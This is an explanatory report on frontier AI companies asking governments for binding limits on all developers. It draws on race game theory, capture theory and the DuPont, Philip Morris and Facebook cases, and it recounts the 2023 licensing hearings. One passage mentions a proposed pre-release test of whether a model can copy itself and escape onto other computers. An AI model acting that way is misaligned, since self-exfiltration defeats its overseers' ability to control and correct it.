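# AI developers asking governments to impose binding limits on all competitors

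## Why a company that wants to slow down would ask for a law

Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI systems have repeatedly asked governments to impose binding limits on AI development. These limits would be legal duties or restrictions, backed by penalties, and would apply to every competitor, including the companies that asked for them. Some requests have been mild, such as a duty to publish safety tests. Others would let a government stop the release of a model, or would slow the technology's improvement. The most recent came on 30 November 2026. As VandeHei and Allen report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published an outline for a law within hours of a memo in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, co-founders of OpenAI, argued for shared limits on superintelligence. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed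 a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

Only a few companies work at this level, and people in the field call them frontier developers. The guest list of a White House meeting in September 2026 roughly shows who they are. According to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), it included leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX, along with the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) describes these firms as racing for market share and investors' money, and adds that Anthropic, then the most vocal in asking for a slowdown, was winning. They also compete for researchers. A lead may also grow over time. Amodei wrote in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress had sped up since the summer mainly because AI systems now do part of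 the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. If he is right, a firm that pauses for three months may end up more than three months behind.

Many people inside these companies say they would like to go slower but cannot. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. The signatories gave "intense competitive pressure" as their reason for not acting alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An analysis in Lawfare quotes one market-leading developer as saying that it would expect to slow down or pause if others at or near the frontier verifiably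 did the same.

The fear of losing the lead is partly about money, but a company that cared only about safety could share it. If its managers believe they are more careful than their rivals, they will think that giving up the lead makes the world more dangerous, so they have a moral reason to keep racing. The managers of every other firm can believe the same about themselves.

### The problem as a game

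A small game with invented numbers shows the difficulty precisely. Two firms each choose to race or slow down. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the firm choosing the row, and the second is the payoff to its rival.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Firm races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If its rival slows, a firm gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If its rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. Racing is better either way, so both firms race and get 2 each, though each would get 3 if both slowed. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Promising each other to slow down doesn't solve it, because a firm that believes its rival's promise still does better by breaking its own.

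If a government fines firms that race, each firm faces an expected penalty equal to the chance of detection multiplied by the fine. Without the fine, racing beats slowing by 1 in both columns, so any expected penalty above 1 makes slowing the best choice whatever the rival does. With a one-in-four chance of detection and a fine of 5, the expected penalty is 1.25. If the rival slows, racing then yields 2.75 and slowing yields 3. If the rival races, racing yields 0.75 and slowing yields 1. Both firms therefore slow, neither pays a fine, and each gets 3 instead of 2, so a firm can want a law against its own conduct out of self-interest.

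If the law is weaker, with the same odds of detection but a fine of only 3, the expected penalty falls to 0.75. Both firms keep racing, and each gets 1.25 after expected fines, which is less than it would get with no law. Detection matters as much as the size of the fine, and much of what a frontier developer does happens on its own computers before the public sees any product, which is why there is interest in evaluators who work inside the companies.

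Now suppose there is a third developer that the law cannot reach, such as a laboratory in another country. It always races, stays behind as long as at least one of the two regulated firms races, and overtakes them with probability *q* if both slow. If it overtakes them, each regulated firm gets 1, the same as a firm whose rival leaves it behind. Slowing together is therefore worth 3 − 2*q* to each firm. The expected penalty must now exceed 1 + 2*q* to make slowing the best choice in every case, because a firm that races while the other slows also avoids the risk of being overtaken by the outsider. If *q* is greater than one half, slowing together is worth less than the 2 that each firm got from the race. A sufficiently heavy fine would still make both slow down, but neither would have a selfish reason to ask for it.

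For American firms the outsider is usually China. Axios reports a fear among US laboratories and policymakers that slowing alone would give China the lead, with Chinese open-weight models (models that anyone can download, run and modify) already closing the gap. The size of *q* depends on how long the slowdown lasts compared with the American lead. Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes slowing down without stopping and maintaining export controls, which in the game keeps *q* low. Lifland, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), thinks this is not enough, because he expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He therefore thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. Both accept that the outsider limits what a domestic law can do, but they disagree about how much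 time safety requires.

The numbers in the table are also open to doubt. Amodei argues that careful conduct can benefit a company. He says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then take much more interest in the practice. He calls this a race to the top. If care earned a company more than 1 in staff, customers and reputation, slowing would be its best choice even without a law. His own plan suggests that he does not think the reward is that large. In September he committed Anthropic unilaterally to admitting outside evaluators, but left limits on the rate of progress to coordination among companies with government support. The table also leaves out everyone except the two firms. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman point out that competition drives progress,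 gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power, so slowing together could benefit the firms without benefiting anyone else.

### What formal models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) replaces the choice between two speeds with a sliding scale. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random draw between 0 and a number *μ*, and each team picks a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, so at *e* = 1 a team considers a rival's success no better than a disaster.

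When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or full safety if that exceeds 1. With full enmity and *μ* = 1, the chance of disaster is one half for two teams and four fifths for five. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces it to zero. If two fully hostile teams learn their own capabilities, or both teams', the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to cut corners on safety.

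The arithmetic supports a common rule because a legal minimum of full safety subtracts the same amount from every team's score. In the no-information case, this removes the risk of disaster without changing the order of finish, and with two fully hostile teams it doubles each team's expected payoff from one quarter to one half. But these results rely on the severe assumptions that there is one race with one winner, each team chooses once, and no team can respond to what another does. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that most models of AI races still assume that the winner takes all, even though advanced AI may support several products side by side.

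In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) asked when regulating such a race would help. In their model, the race runs over many rounds, with a small benefit for whoever is ahead in each round and a large prize at the end. Unsafe developers move faster by a speed factor *s* and save the cost of precautions, but run a risk *p* of a setback that wipes out their gains. Developers copy strategies that do well, and Han and colleagues worked out which behaviour spreads.

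When the prize is near, the effect of regulation depends on *p*, the risk of disaster from unsafe development, and *s*, the speed of unsafe developers relative to safe ones. Safe development is better for developers as a group if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, but it spreads without regulation only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). If unsafe developers move one and a half times as fast, these thresholds are about 0.33 and 0.78. Below 0.33, a rule lowers welfare by forbidding risks that were worth taking. Between the thresholds, regulation helps because developers would all be better off safe but drift into unsafe development. Above 0.78, the danger is enough to make developers cautious, so a rule changes nothing. When the prize is far off, safe strategies generally do well without regulation, and under some conditions risk-taking needs encouragement.

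"Welfare" here means the average benefit to the developers in the race. Han and colleagues found that their results hold when the racers share the setback among themselves, but their measure of welfare leaves out harm to people outside the race. In the zone where regulation does harm, the harm is therefore to developers, and a 30 per cent risk that looks acceptable to them might look very different to the public.

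Models differ on whether a danger that threatens every firm at once removes the need for a law. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the cost of a catastrophe falls on all players alike, whoever deploys first. The cost therefore doesn't affect each player's decision whether to go first, and all of them deploy too early. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful result by letting two firms adjust their speed continuously and watch each other. In their model, safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk grows with the gap. If the risk is low, the only stable outcome is a race. If it is high, racing forever is no longer stable, and self-interest alone can keep the firms at a safe pace. In between,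 both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects of the other.

The race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has the same three regions. If each player must always play safe or always play unsafe, only unsafe play is stable when the maximum risk of losing everything is below about 52 per cent, and only safe play is stable when it is above about 92 per cent. Both are stable in between.

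Slowing firms by law is easier in the middle region than in the prisoner's dilemma, because the law only has to convince each firm that the other will slow, not outweigh a constant incentive to race. Whether firms are convinced depends largely on whether they can see what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues found that information made matters worse, but the teams in their model could not respond to one another's moves, as real companies can. Fudenberg and Koh's later model therefore seems the better guide on this point, and it implies that even a disclosure law can affect how fast companies move.

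The firms in the model count only their own lost profits, not the harm to the rest of society. A risk can therefore be far too high for society but still too low to stop two companies from racing, and the case for a penalty is strongest in that situation.

### From disclosure to limits on pace

The limits that companies have requested vary widely in what they would stop a developer from doing. The list below orders them roughly from mildest to strictest.

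1. Disclosure. A developer must publish a safety framework, a document that lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act work mainly in this way, and both, as an article in Lawfare explains, apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Such a cut-off is a coverage threshold. Anthropic supported laws of this kind, but in *Policy on the AI Exponential* it called transparency alone no longer sufficient.
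2. Incident reports. A developer must tell the authorities or the public when a model causes serious harm or does something dangerous.
3. Audits. Outsiders check the developer's claims, either in periodic tests or as embedded evaluators, who have continuing access much like an employee's. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.
4. Licensing. A developer needs the government's permission before it trains or releases certain models.
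5. Power to block a model. The government can forbid a release or order a model withdrawn. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports Amodei asking for this in June 2026, by analogy with cars, aircraft and drugs. His November outline extends it to training and to use inside the company.
6. Limits on pace. The law restrains the rate of improvement itself. Amodei proposes that for 60 to 90 days a markedly more capable model may not help to build its successors. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

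The ranking is rough. A broad licensing scheme, which makes developers wait for approval, can be stricter than a blocking power that officials rarely use. Any of the six can have almost no effect if its coverage threshold is high enough. "Pacing" is the vaguest, and the think tank IFP notes in a report that the employees' request could cover many policies. IFP suggests defining pacing as shifting staff and computing power away from the riskiest automated research once that research crosses a set threshold.

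### What a law offers that a pledge does not

Companies can promise any of these things without a law, and they have. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of the largest AI companies joined President Trump in signing an accord that included internal monitoring, outside reviews and board oversight. CBS News (2026), in the headline of its report on the signing, quotes a description of the accord's controls as "morally binding". Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that the accord creates no legally binding rules.

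In the game, such a pledge barely changes the payoffs. A signatory that races may suffer some embarrassment, but that penalty has to exceed 1 to deter it. A law can set the penalty, compel the inspections that make detection likely, and bind companies that would never have signed, including ones that do not yet exist. In Amodei's words, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." A law can also permit agreements that rivals may not be able to make safely in private. A lawsuit filed in September 2026 accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of breaking antitrust law by coordinating to slow development (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

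As an experiment, Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period on its own, shorter than the 60 to 90 days it wants the law to require of everyone. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, which Lifland estimates postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These modest steps are about what one would expect from a company that wants to slow down but doubts that its rivals will follow.

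A company may ask for binding limits on all AI developers because it wants to slow down, because it wants an advantage over competitors, or for both reasons, even in the same proposal. A company that wants to slow down may be willing to do so if its competitors must too, and only a government can make them all comply. A company that wants an advantage may expect the rules to cost it less than they cost others, or hope that a mild law will take the place of a stricter one. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, saw this second motive in Amodei's November plan. He called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that firms have bent to their own benefit, and described its requirements as "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but smaller developers cannot.

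## Industries that asked to be regulated before AI

Sacks's charge of regulatory capture draws on an old argument in economics. Capture in the strict sense requires that firms gain at the public's expense, but a rule can enrich the firm that asked for it and still protect the public. DuPont, Philip Morris and Facebook all asked for regulation they stood to gain from, with very different results.

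### Why a firm might want regulation

George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain their own regulation and benefit most from it, whereas many economists had assumed that governments regulate to protect the public when markets fail. He listed four things an industry might want from the state's power to compel and prohibit, which no company has: cash subsidies, barriers against new competitors, measures against substitute products, and price-fixing. He thought barriers were often worth more than cash, because newcomers would arrive to share a subsidy. American oil refiners, for example, had obtained import quotas that cost consumers about $5 billion a year, although $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the refiners if they could have kept newcomers from sharing it. Voters put up with such schemes because each loses too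 little to bother learning about them, while the industry has enough at stake to offer politicians votes and money.

Stigler tested the idea on truck weight limits. Every American state had them in the early 1930s, and the railways, which were losing short-haul freight to trucks, wanted strict limits. He found that states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where roads were good, and where rail journeys were long, so that trucks competed less with trains. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Stigler admitted that a similar test of when states began to license occupations gave weak results.

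Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, though the article has become the standard reference for the idea. A critic in ProMarket calls his most famous line, that industries as a rule acquire their regulation, an overclaim. Stigler's own evidence also shows that large firms can't count on getting the rules they want. Small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, and the smallest refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of the oil they processed, against 3.8 per cent for the largest.

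Sam Peltzman, who developed the theory further, takes the milder view that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still favour big, established firms, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, and a large company can afford that proof far more easily than a small one. The American banking reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but many smaller banks left the business because compliance cost so much.

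In 1975 James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock explained why polluters may prefer a quota to a tax. *The Positive Political Economy of Instrument Choice in Environmental Policy* (Keohane, Revesz and Stavins, 1997) sets out the argument. To illustrate it with invented numbers, suppose 100 identical firms each make 10 units at an average cost of $10 and sell them for $10 each, so none earns more than a normal return. To reduce pollution, the government wants to cut total output from 1,000 units to 800. At that quantity, buyers will pay $12 a unit.

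- Under a quota, each firm may make only 8 units. Average cost rises slightly, say to $10.50, because the plants now run below their cheapest scale. Each firm earns $1.50 on each of its 8 units, or $12, where it earned nothing extra before.
- Under a tax of $2 a unit, firms lose money until some of them close. Once 80 remain, each making 10 units, the price is $12 and the firms again earn nothing extra. The government collects $1,600.

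Buyers pay $12 either way, but the quota leaves $1,200 with the polluters, who may therefore prefer it even to no regulation. They keep this gain only as long as new firms stay out. If new firms could enter under the same 8-unit limit, they would do so until the price fell to $10.50. Keohane and colleagues note that American pollution law has typically set much stricter standards for new plants than for old ones, which helps keep new firms out.

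The evidence that firms behave this way is weaker than the theory. Keohane and colleagues report that Maloney and McCormick found that limits on cotton dust raised the stock market value of cotton producers, as the theory predicts, but that a more thorough study by Hughes, Magat and Ricks reached the opposite conclusion. Polluters' preference for quotas also doesn't prove that quotas are bad policy. In *Polluters' Profits and Political Response*, Yohe replied to Buchanan and Tullock that economists' general preference for taxes is not entirely well founded when costs and benefits are uncertain.

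Buchanan and Tullock's identical firms all gain together, but *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) examines how one firm can gain at the others' expense. It models a market with one dominant firm and many small rivals, where a rule raises production costs for every firm. The small firms then produce less, which pushes up the price. The dominant firm is sure to gain if, at its original level of output, the rule raises the price it can charge by more than it raises its own average cost.

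To put this in symbols, let the rule add *c* to the small firms' cost of making one more unit and *k* to the dominant firm's average cost. For every extra dollar on the price, the small firms supply *s* more units and buyers want *d* fewer. If the dominant firm keeps its output constant, the price rises by *c* × *s*/(*s* + *d*), so the dominant firm gains when

*c* × *s*/(*s* + *d*) > *k*.

If the rule costs small firms $5 a unit and the dominant firm $2, and *s* is 3 and *d* is 1, the price rises by $3.75. The dominant firm then earns $1.75 more on every unit after covering its own extra $2. If buyers can easily go without the product, so that *d* is 6, the price rises by only $1.67, which does not cover the dominant firm's extra cost. The dominant firm therefore gains most from a burdensome rule when customers have few alternatives. Salop and Scheffman add that a whole industry can profit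 from a rule that raises every firm's costs equally, if newcomers cannot enter, buyers are not very sensitive to price, and the rule adds more to the cost of an extra unit than to average cost.

For a dominant firm, seeking regulation that raises its rivals' costs is cheaper than selling at a loss to drive them out. The firm gains at once, even if its rivals survive. Keohane and colleagues give an example from the 1980s, when the United States removed most of the lead from petrol through a system of tradeable permits. Companies with large refineries could remove the lead at relatively low cost and supported the system, while those with small refineries fought it. But a possible advantage doesn't always lead to political support. Leone and Jackson found that legislators with a paper producer in their district voted against water pollution controls whether or not that producer stood to gain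 on its competitors.

Salop and Scheffman's measure of welfare counts gains and losses to buyers and sellers but not to anyone else, such as children who breathed in lead. A rule can therefore meet their test for raising rivals' costs and still be worth having.

Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), described how selfish and principled supporters of a rule come to work together. In 1976 he had joined a government council that reviewed proposed regulations, hoping to teach the regulators some economics. He was surprised to find that some companies were afraid he and his colleagues would get rid of costly rules. He compared this to laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on principle, and bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because they shut down the legal competition. Yandle thought such alliances did best where the public was already worried about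 a problem and the proposed solution also moved money towards an organised group. His theory explains why a rule passes, but the bootleggers' support has no bearing on whether Sunday drinking does enough harm to justify the law.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were for decades the standard gases in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. In 1974 two chemists suggested that CFCs were rising into the stratosphere and destroying the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, resisted restrictions for most of the next decade, but promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how the business declined in the meantime. American consumers and then regulators turned against CFC aerosols, and US producers lost an estimated 20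 per cent of the world market as a result. Overcapacity kept the real price of CFCs flat for more than ten years. DuPont had identified substitutes by the late 1970s, but customers would not pay more for them while CFCs were on sale, and the company stopped funding the research.

British scientists discovered the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. In September 1986 DuPont publicly supported a United Nations protocol to limit CFC emissions worldwide. The company still saw no immediate danger at current levels, but accepted that nobody could specify a safe rate of growth. It said substitutes could be available in volume in about five years, given incentives that neither the market nor regulators had provided.

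DuPont had good commercial reasons to want those incentives. Maxwell and Briscoe report projections that the substitutes would sell for five to ten times the price of the two main CFCs. Few companies had the expertise to make them, and the gas was such a small part of the cost of a refrigerator that buyers would hardly notice the increase. According to Dialogue Earth, DuPont applied for more than 20 patents on CFC alternatives around the time of the treaty. A global agreement would also bind European producers, who had kept their aerosol sales when the Americans lost theirs. When the US government was deciding how to divide the shrinking production, DuPont supported free permits for existing producers and opposed an auction, as one would expect from Buchanan and Tullock's argument.

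The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required CFC production to fall by half by 2000. DuPont would have preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years, but supported the treaty because it feared a faster phase-out under American law. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Two years later, governments meeting in London agreed to end production by 2000, and the United States then moved its deadline forward to 1995.

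The rules soon went further than DuPont wanted. Congress taxed the windfall profits from the restricted supply of CFCs. It also limited HCFCs, a family of substitutes that DuPont had planned to use to meet up to 40 per cent of future CFC demand. Electronics manufacturers, who had bought the most profitable of the remaining CFCs, switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions or stopped cleaning them, so they did not need a replacement.

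For the public, the treaty was a success. *Benefits of the CFC Phaseout*, a fact sheet from the US Environmental Protection Agency, put ozone loss at middle latitudes at about 3 per cent in the north and 6 per cent in the south, and estimated that the loss would eventually have reached 20 per cent or more without limits on CFCs. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) credits the chemical industry with helping to make the protocol work after first opposing it.

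DuPont always maintained that it had followed the science. Maxwell and Briscoe give more weight to its commercial interests, public alarm and the threat of domestic regulation. The two explanations are hard to separate because the company changed its position when the scientific evidence was getting stronger and its CFC business was getting weaker. Whatever its motive, DuPont could sell its expensive substitutes only if CFCs left the market, which was also what protecting the public required. Governments could also tighten the treaty as evidence came in, with or without the approval of the companies that had supported it. Of the three cases, this one best supports the view that a self-interested request can lead to a rule that serves the public.

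### Philip Morris and the tobacco law

Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, fought regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) up to the Supreme Court. In February 2000, before the court ruled, the company announced that it would seek FDA regulation. The court decided in March that the FDA had no authority over tobacco, but Philip Morris kept asking Congress to create that authority. Public health groups wanted the same law and took part in long negotiations over its terms, so it had both of Yandle's kinds of supporter. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009) records that the bill passed the Senate in 2004 and the House in 2008. It became law in June 2009.

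Philip Morris asked for national manufacturing standards and for action against counterfeit and contraband cigarettes, which it said created an "unlevel playing field", according to Convenience Store News' *Philip Morris Affirms Support of FDA Measures*. Its competitors opposed the FDA regulation bill and complained that it would help the market leader consolidate its position, according to Reason's *The Long Wait for FDA-Approved Cancer Sticks*. The Washington Examiner's *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat 'tobacco industry'* (2009) puts the company's share at more than half of the US cigarette market. Limits on advertising help a firm in that position because they make it harder for smaller brands to win over its customers. *Thank You for Regulating*, a law review article written before the bill passed, argues that FDA regulation would help Philip Morris and harm the agency.

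The *Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act* (2009) gave Philip Morris much of what it had asked for. One of the law's three titles covers illicit trade. Cigarettes already on the market in February 2007 could stay, while later products generally needed the FDA's permission, the kind of barrier to entry that Stigler described. Congress also forbade the FDA to ban cigarettes outright or reduce their nicotine to zero.

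Health groups also won real powers for the government, which could now restrict the sale, distribution and advertising of tobacco wherever this would protect public health (U.S. House of Representatives committee report, 2009). The law banned cigarettes with fruit and sweet flavours, banned labels such as "light" and "mild", and required larger warnings. But the FDA was slow to use its strongest powers. A federal appeals court struck down its first set of graphic warnings in 2012. The law had left menthol cigarettes on sale, and the agency did not propose banning them until 2022, then withdrew the proposal in January 2025. That same month it proposed a limit on nicotine, more than fifteen years after Congress had given it the power to set one.

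About 21 per cent of American adults smoked in 2009 and about 11 per cent in 2023. It is unclear how much of the decline the 2009 tobacco law caused, because smoking had been falling for decades and Congress also sharply raised the federal cigarette tax that year. The law probably left the public better off than no regulation would have, but it is much weaker evidence than the Montreal Protocol that a self-interested request for regulation can be trusted. DuPont had a replacement to sell for the chemicals the protocol restricted, whereas Philip Morris expected to go on selling cigarettes and so had reason to want a regulator that would make its business more stable, but not one that would end it.

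### Facebook and internet regulation

In March 2019, a year after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an article in the Washington Post asking governments for new rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and the transfer of data between services. He recommended that other countries adopt privacy rules like the European Union's data protection law, which already bound Facebook in Europe. Facebook followed this with a white paper on content rules in 2020 and an advertising campaign for updated internet regulation.

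The most specific request came in March 2021, when Zuckerberg testified to Congress about Section 230, the 1996 provision that protects websites from liability for what their users post. He proposed that platforms should keep this protection only if they could show that they had adequate systems to find and remove unlawful content. Failure to catch a particular post would not count against them. Facebook already had automated filters and employed tens of thousands of people on safety and security, so it would have had little trouble meeting this standard, while a new competitor would have had to build similar systems. Zuckerberg said the standard could vary with a platform's size, which would have reduced Facebook's advantage by an amount that depended on details he left open. Some politicians were then calling for Facebook to be broken up, which was a much greater threat to the company than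 content rules.

By 2025 Congress had passed neither a general privacy law nor the change to Section 230 that Zuckerberg had proposed. In Europe, Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the internal market, dismissed the 2020 white paper as insufficient. The EU adopted its Digital Services Act in 2022. The act puts its heaviest duties on services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU and allows fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. Facebook's requests are therefore not evidence that self-interested lobbying serves the public, because Congress did not enact Zuckerberg's proposals and the European law owed little to him. They do show that a general call for regulation commits a company to little. In January 2025 Zuckerberg complained that Europe had an ever-increasing number of laws "institutionalizing censorship", and said he would work with President Trump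 to push back against governments that went after American companies.

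## 2023: the proposal to license advanced AI

On 16 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a company should need the government's permission to build and release the most powerful models. This was a much stricter rule than the one on online content that Zuckerberg had asked Congress for two years earlier. Microsoft endorsed Altman's idea on 25 May. In July, Dario Amodei asked the same subcommittee to require every new model to pass safety tests.

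### The hearing of 16 May 2023

Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, had called the hearing as the first of a series on rules for AI. He and several colleagues said that Congress had failed to act in time on social media and should not repeat the mistake. The transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024) shows John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asking each witness for two or three reforms in plain English. Altman named three:

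1. A new agency would license any development effort "above a certain scale of capabilities", and could take the licence away.
2. Safety standards would set out tests that a model must pass before release. One example was a test of whether the model can copy itself and escape onto other computers.
3. Independent experts, from neither the company nor the agency, would check whether the model met the standards.

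Lindsey Graham of South Carolina compared AI with nuclear power, where nobody may build a plant without a licence. He suggested that companies would take more care if an agency could put them out of business, and Altman agreed that the agency should have that power.

Altman told Mazie Hirono of Hawaii that he wanted licences for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, not for those people were already using. He said such intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work, might be a long way off. Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked what threshold the law should use. Altman said the easiest measure was the amount of computing power that goes into a model, though the figure would have to change, and might have to fall as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping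 to create new biological agents. Start-ups, independent researchers and open-source projects below the threshold could carry on under lighter rules.

Altman told Peter Welch of Vermont that "the regulatory pressure should be on us", on Google and on the few others in the lead. He warned against a burden that OpenAI could handle and a smaller company could not. Salop and Scheffman had modelled this effect forty years earlier, and Altman offered his threshold as protection against it.

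Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* quoted Blumenthal telling reporters afterwards that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs", but argued that the licensing proposal was not ready to become law.

Senators and a witness raised some of the doubts at the hearing itself. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, said that the companies an agency is supposed to watch usually end up controlling it. He suggested giving anyone harmed by AI a right to sue the company that made it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and industry critic who was testifying, replied that lawsuits can take a decade and that existing law has gaps. Marcus wanted a safety review before release, like the one for new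 drugs. But he also warned of regulatory capture, because the rules might keep small companies out and otherwise change nothing. Blumenthal worried more about resources. He said the companies would "run circles around" any new agency that lacked money and scientific staff.

Cory Booker of New Jersey asked whether a few companies would control the technology. Altman answered that only a few could afford to train the most advanced models in any case, and that having fewer to watch had some benefit, though consumers still needed a choice. He had a point that fewer companies are easier to supervise, but for the same reason an agency has little incentive to help new ones get started.

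IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, Christina Montgomery, instead proposed "precision regulation", which would govern particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. The law would define the riskiest uses. Companies would have to assess how their systems affected people in those uses, test them for bias, and tell customers when they were dealing with a machine. She thought the European Union's draft AI Act took broadly the right approach. She told Graham she did not think the country needed a new agency, because existing regulators already had authority in their own fields, but she accepted that some AI tools might need a licence.

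Hirono pointed out that the same model can write a joke or produce material for election fraud, which makes it hard to regulate AI by its use, as IBM proposed. IBM's approach suits harms that arise in a known setting, such as a biased hiring tool, where a regulator can find the employer and inspect the results. It does much less to stop someone from using a model to help make a biological weapon, because that person will not comply with a requirement to file an impact assessment.

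Hawley also raised an open letter, published that spring, which called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Altman opposed it. He said that the decision to go ahead with a model should depend on tests and audits rather than a fixed waiting period. He expected that OpenAI would one day have to stop because it had found something it did not understand, but said it had not reached that point. OpenAI was not then training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, so the pause would have had little effect on it. The licence he proposed would also have had little effect on OpenAI in 2023, since he meant it for models that did not yet exist.

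### What OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic added

Six days after the hearing, Altman did suggest a limit on how fast AI could advance, in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which he wrote with fellow co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They thought AI might surpass human experts in most fields within ten years, and proposed that the leading developers coordinate before then. Governments could merge the main projects into one, or the developers could agree to limit the growth of frontier AI capability to "a certain rate per year". This was an early version of the pacing that the companies asked for in 2026.

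They also wanted an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The new authority could inspect AI systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely a developer released a model. Tracking computing power and energy use would help it find the projects it needed to supervise. Companies could start on some of this voluntarily, and individual countries could follow. Quartz pointed out weaknesses in the IAEA model, noting that North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors and left the agency in 1994, and that budget cuts have since made it hard to keep up with inspections.

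The three founders wanted no licences or audits, which they called burdensome, for models below "a significant capability threshold". They thought the risks of existing AI were comparable to those of other internet technologies. OpenAI's most far-reaching request therefore exempted everything it was then selling. In the same months, the company was lobbying European officials to soften the AI Act's treatment of general-purpose models.

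Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had built the Iowa supercomputer on which OpenAI developed GPT-4. In the company's *Governing AI* (2023), Microsoft president Brad Smith backed Altman's licensing plan and a new agency to run it. GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI's rewards and minimize its risks?* quotes him as saying that the agency should know about a model's testing before the developer deploys the model.

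Smith's main addition was a second licence, for the data centres where developers train and run such models. To get one, an operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety, and perhaps help enforce export controls. In sensitive cases it would have to know who its customers were, as banks must under anti-money-laundering rules. It might also report computing use that looked like a large training run, so that the regulator could find developers who had not applied for a licence. AI that controls power grids, water systems and similar infrastructure could run only in licensed data centres, whose operators could shut it down if other safeguards failed.

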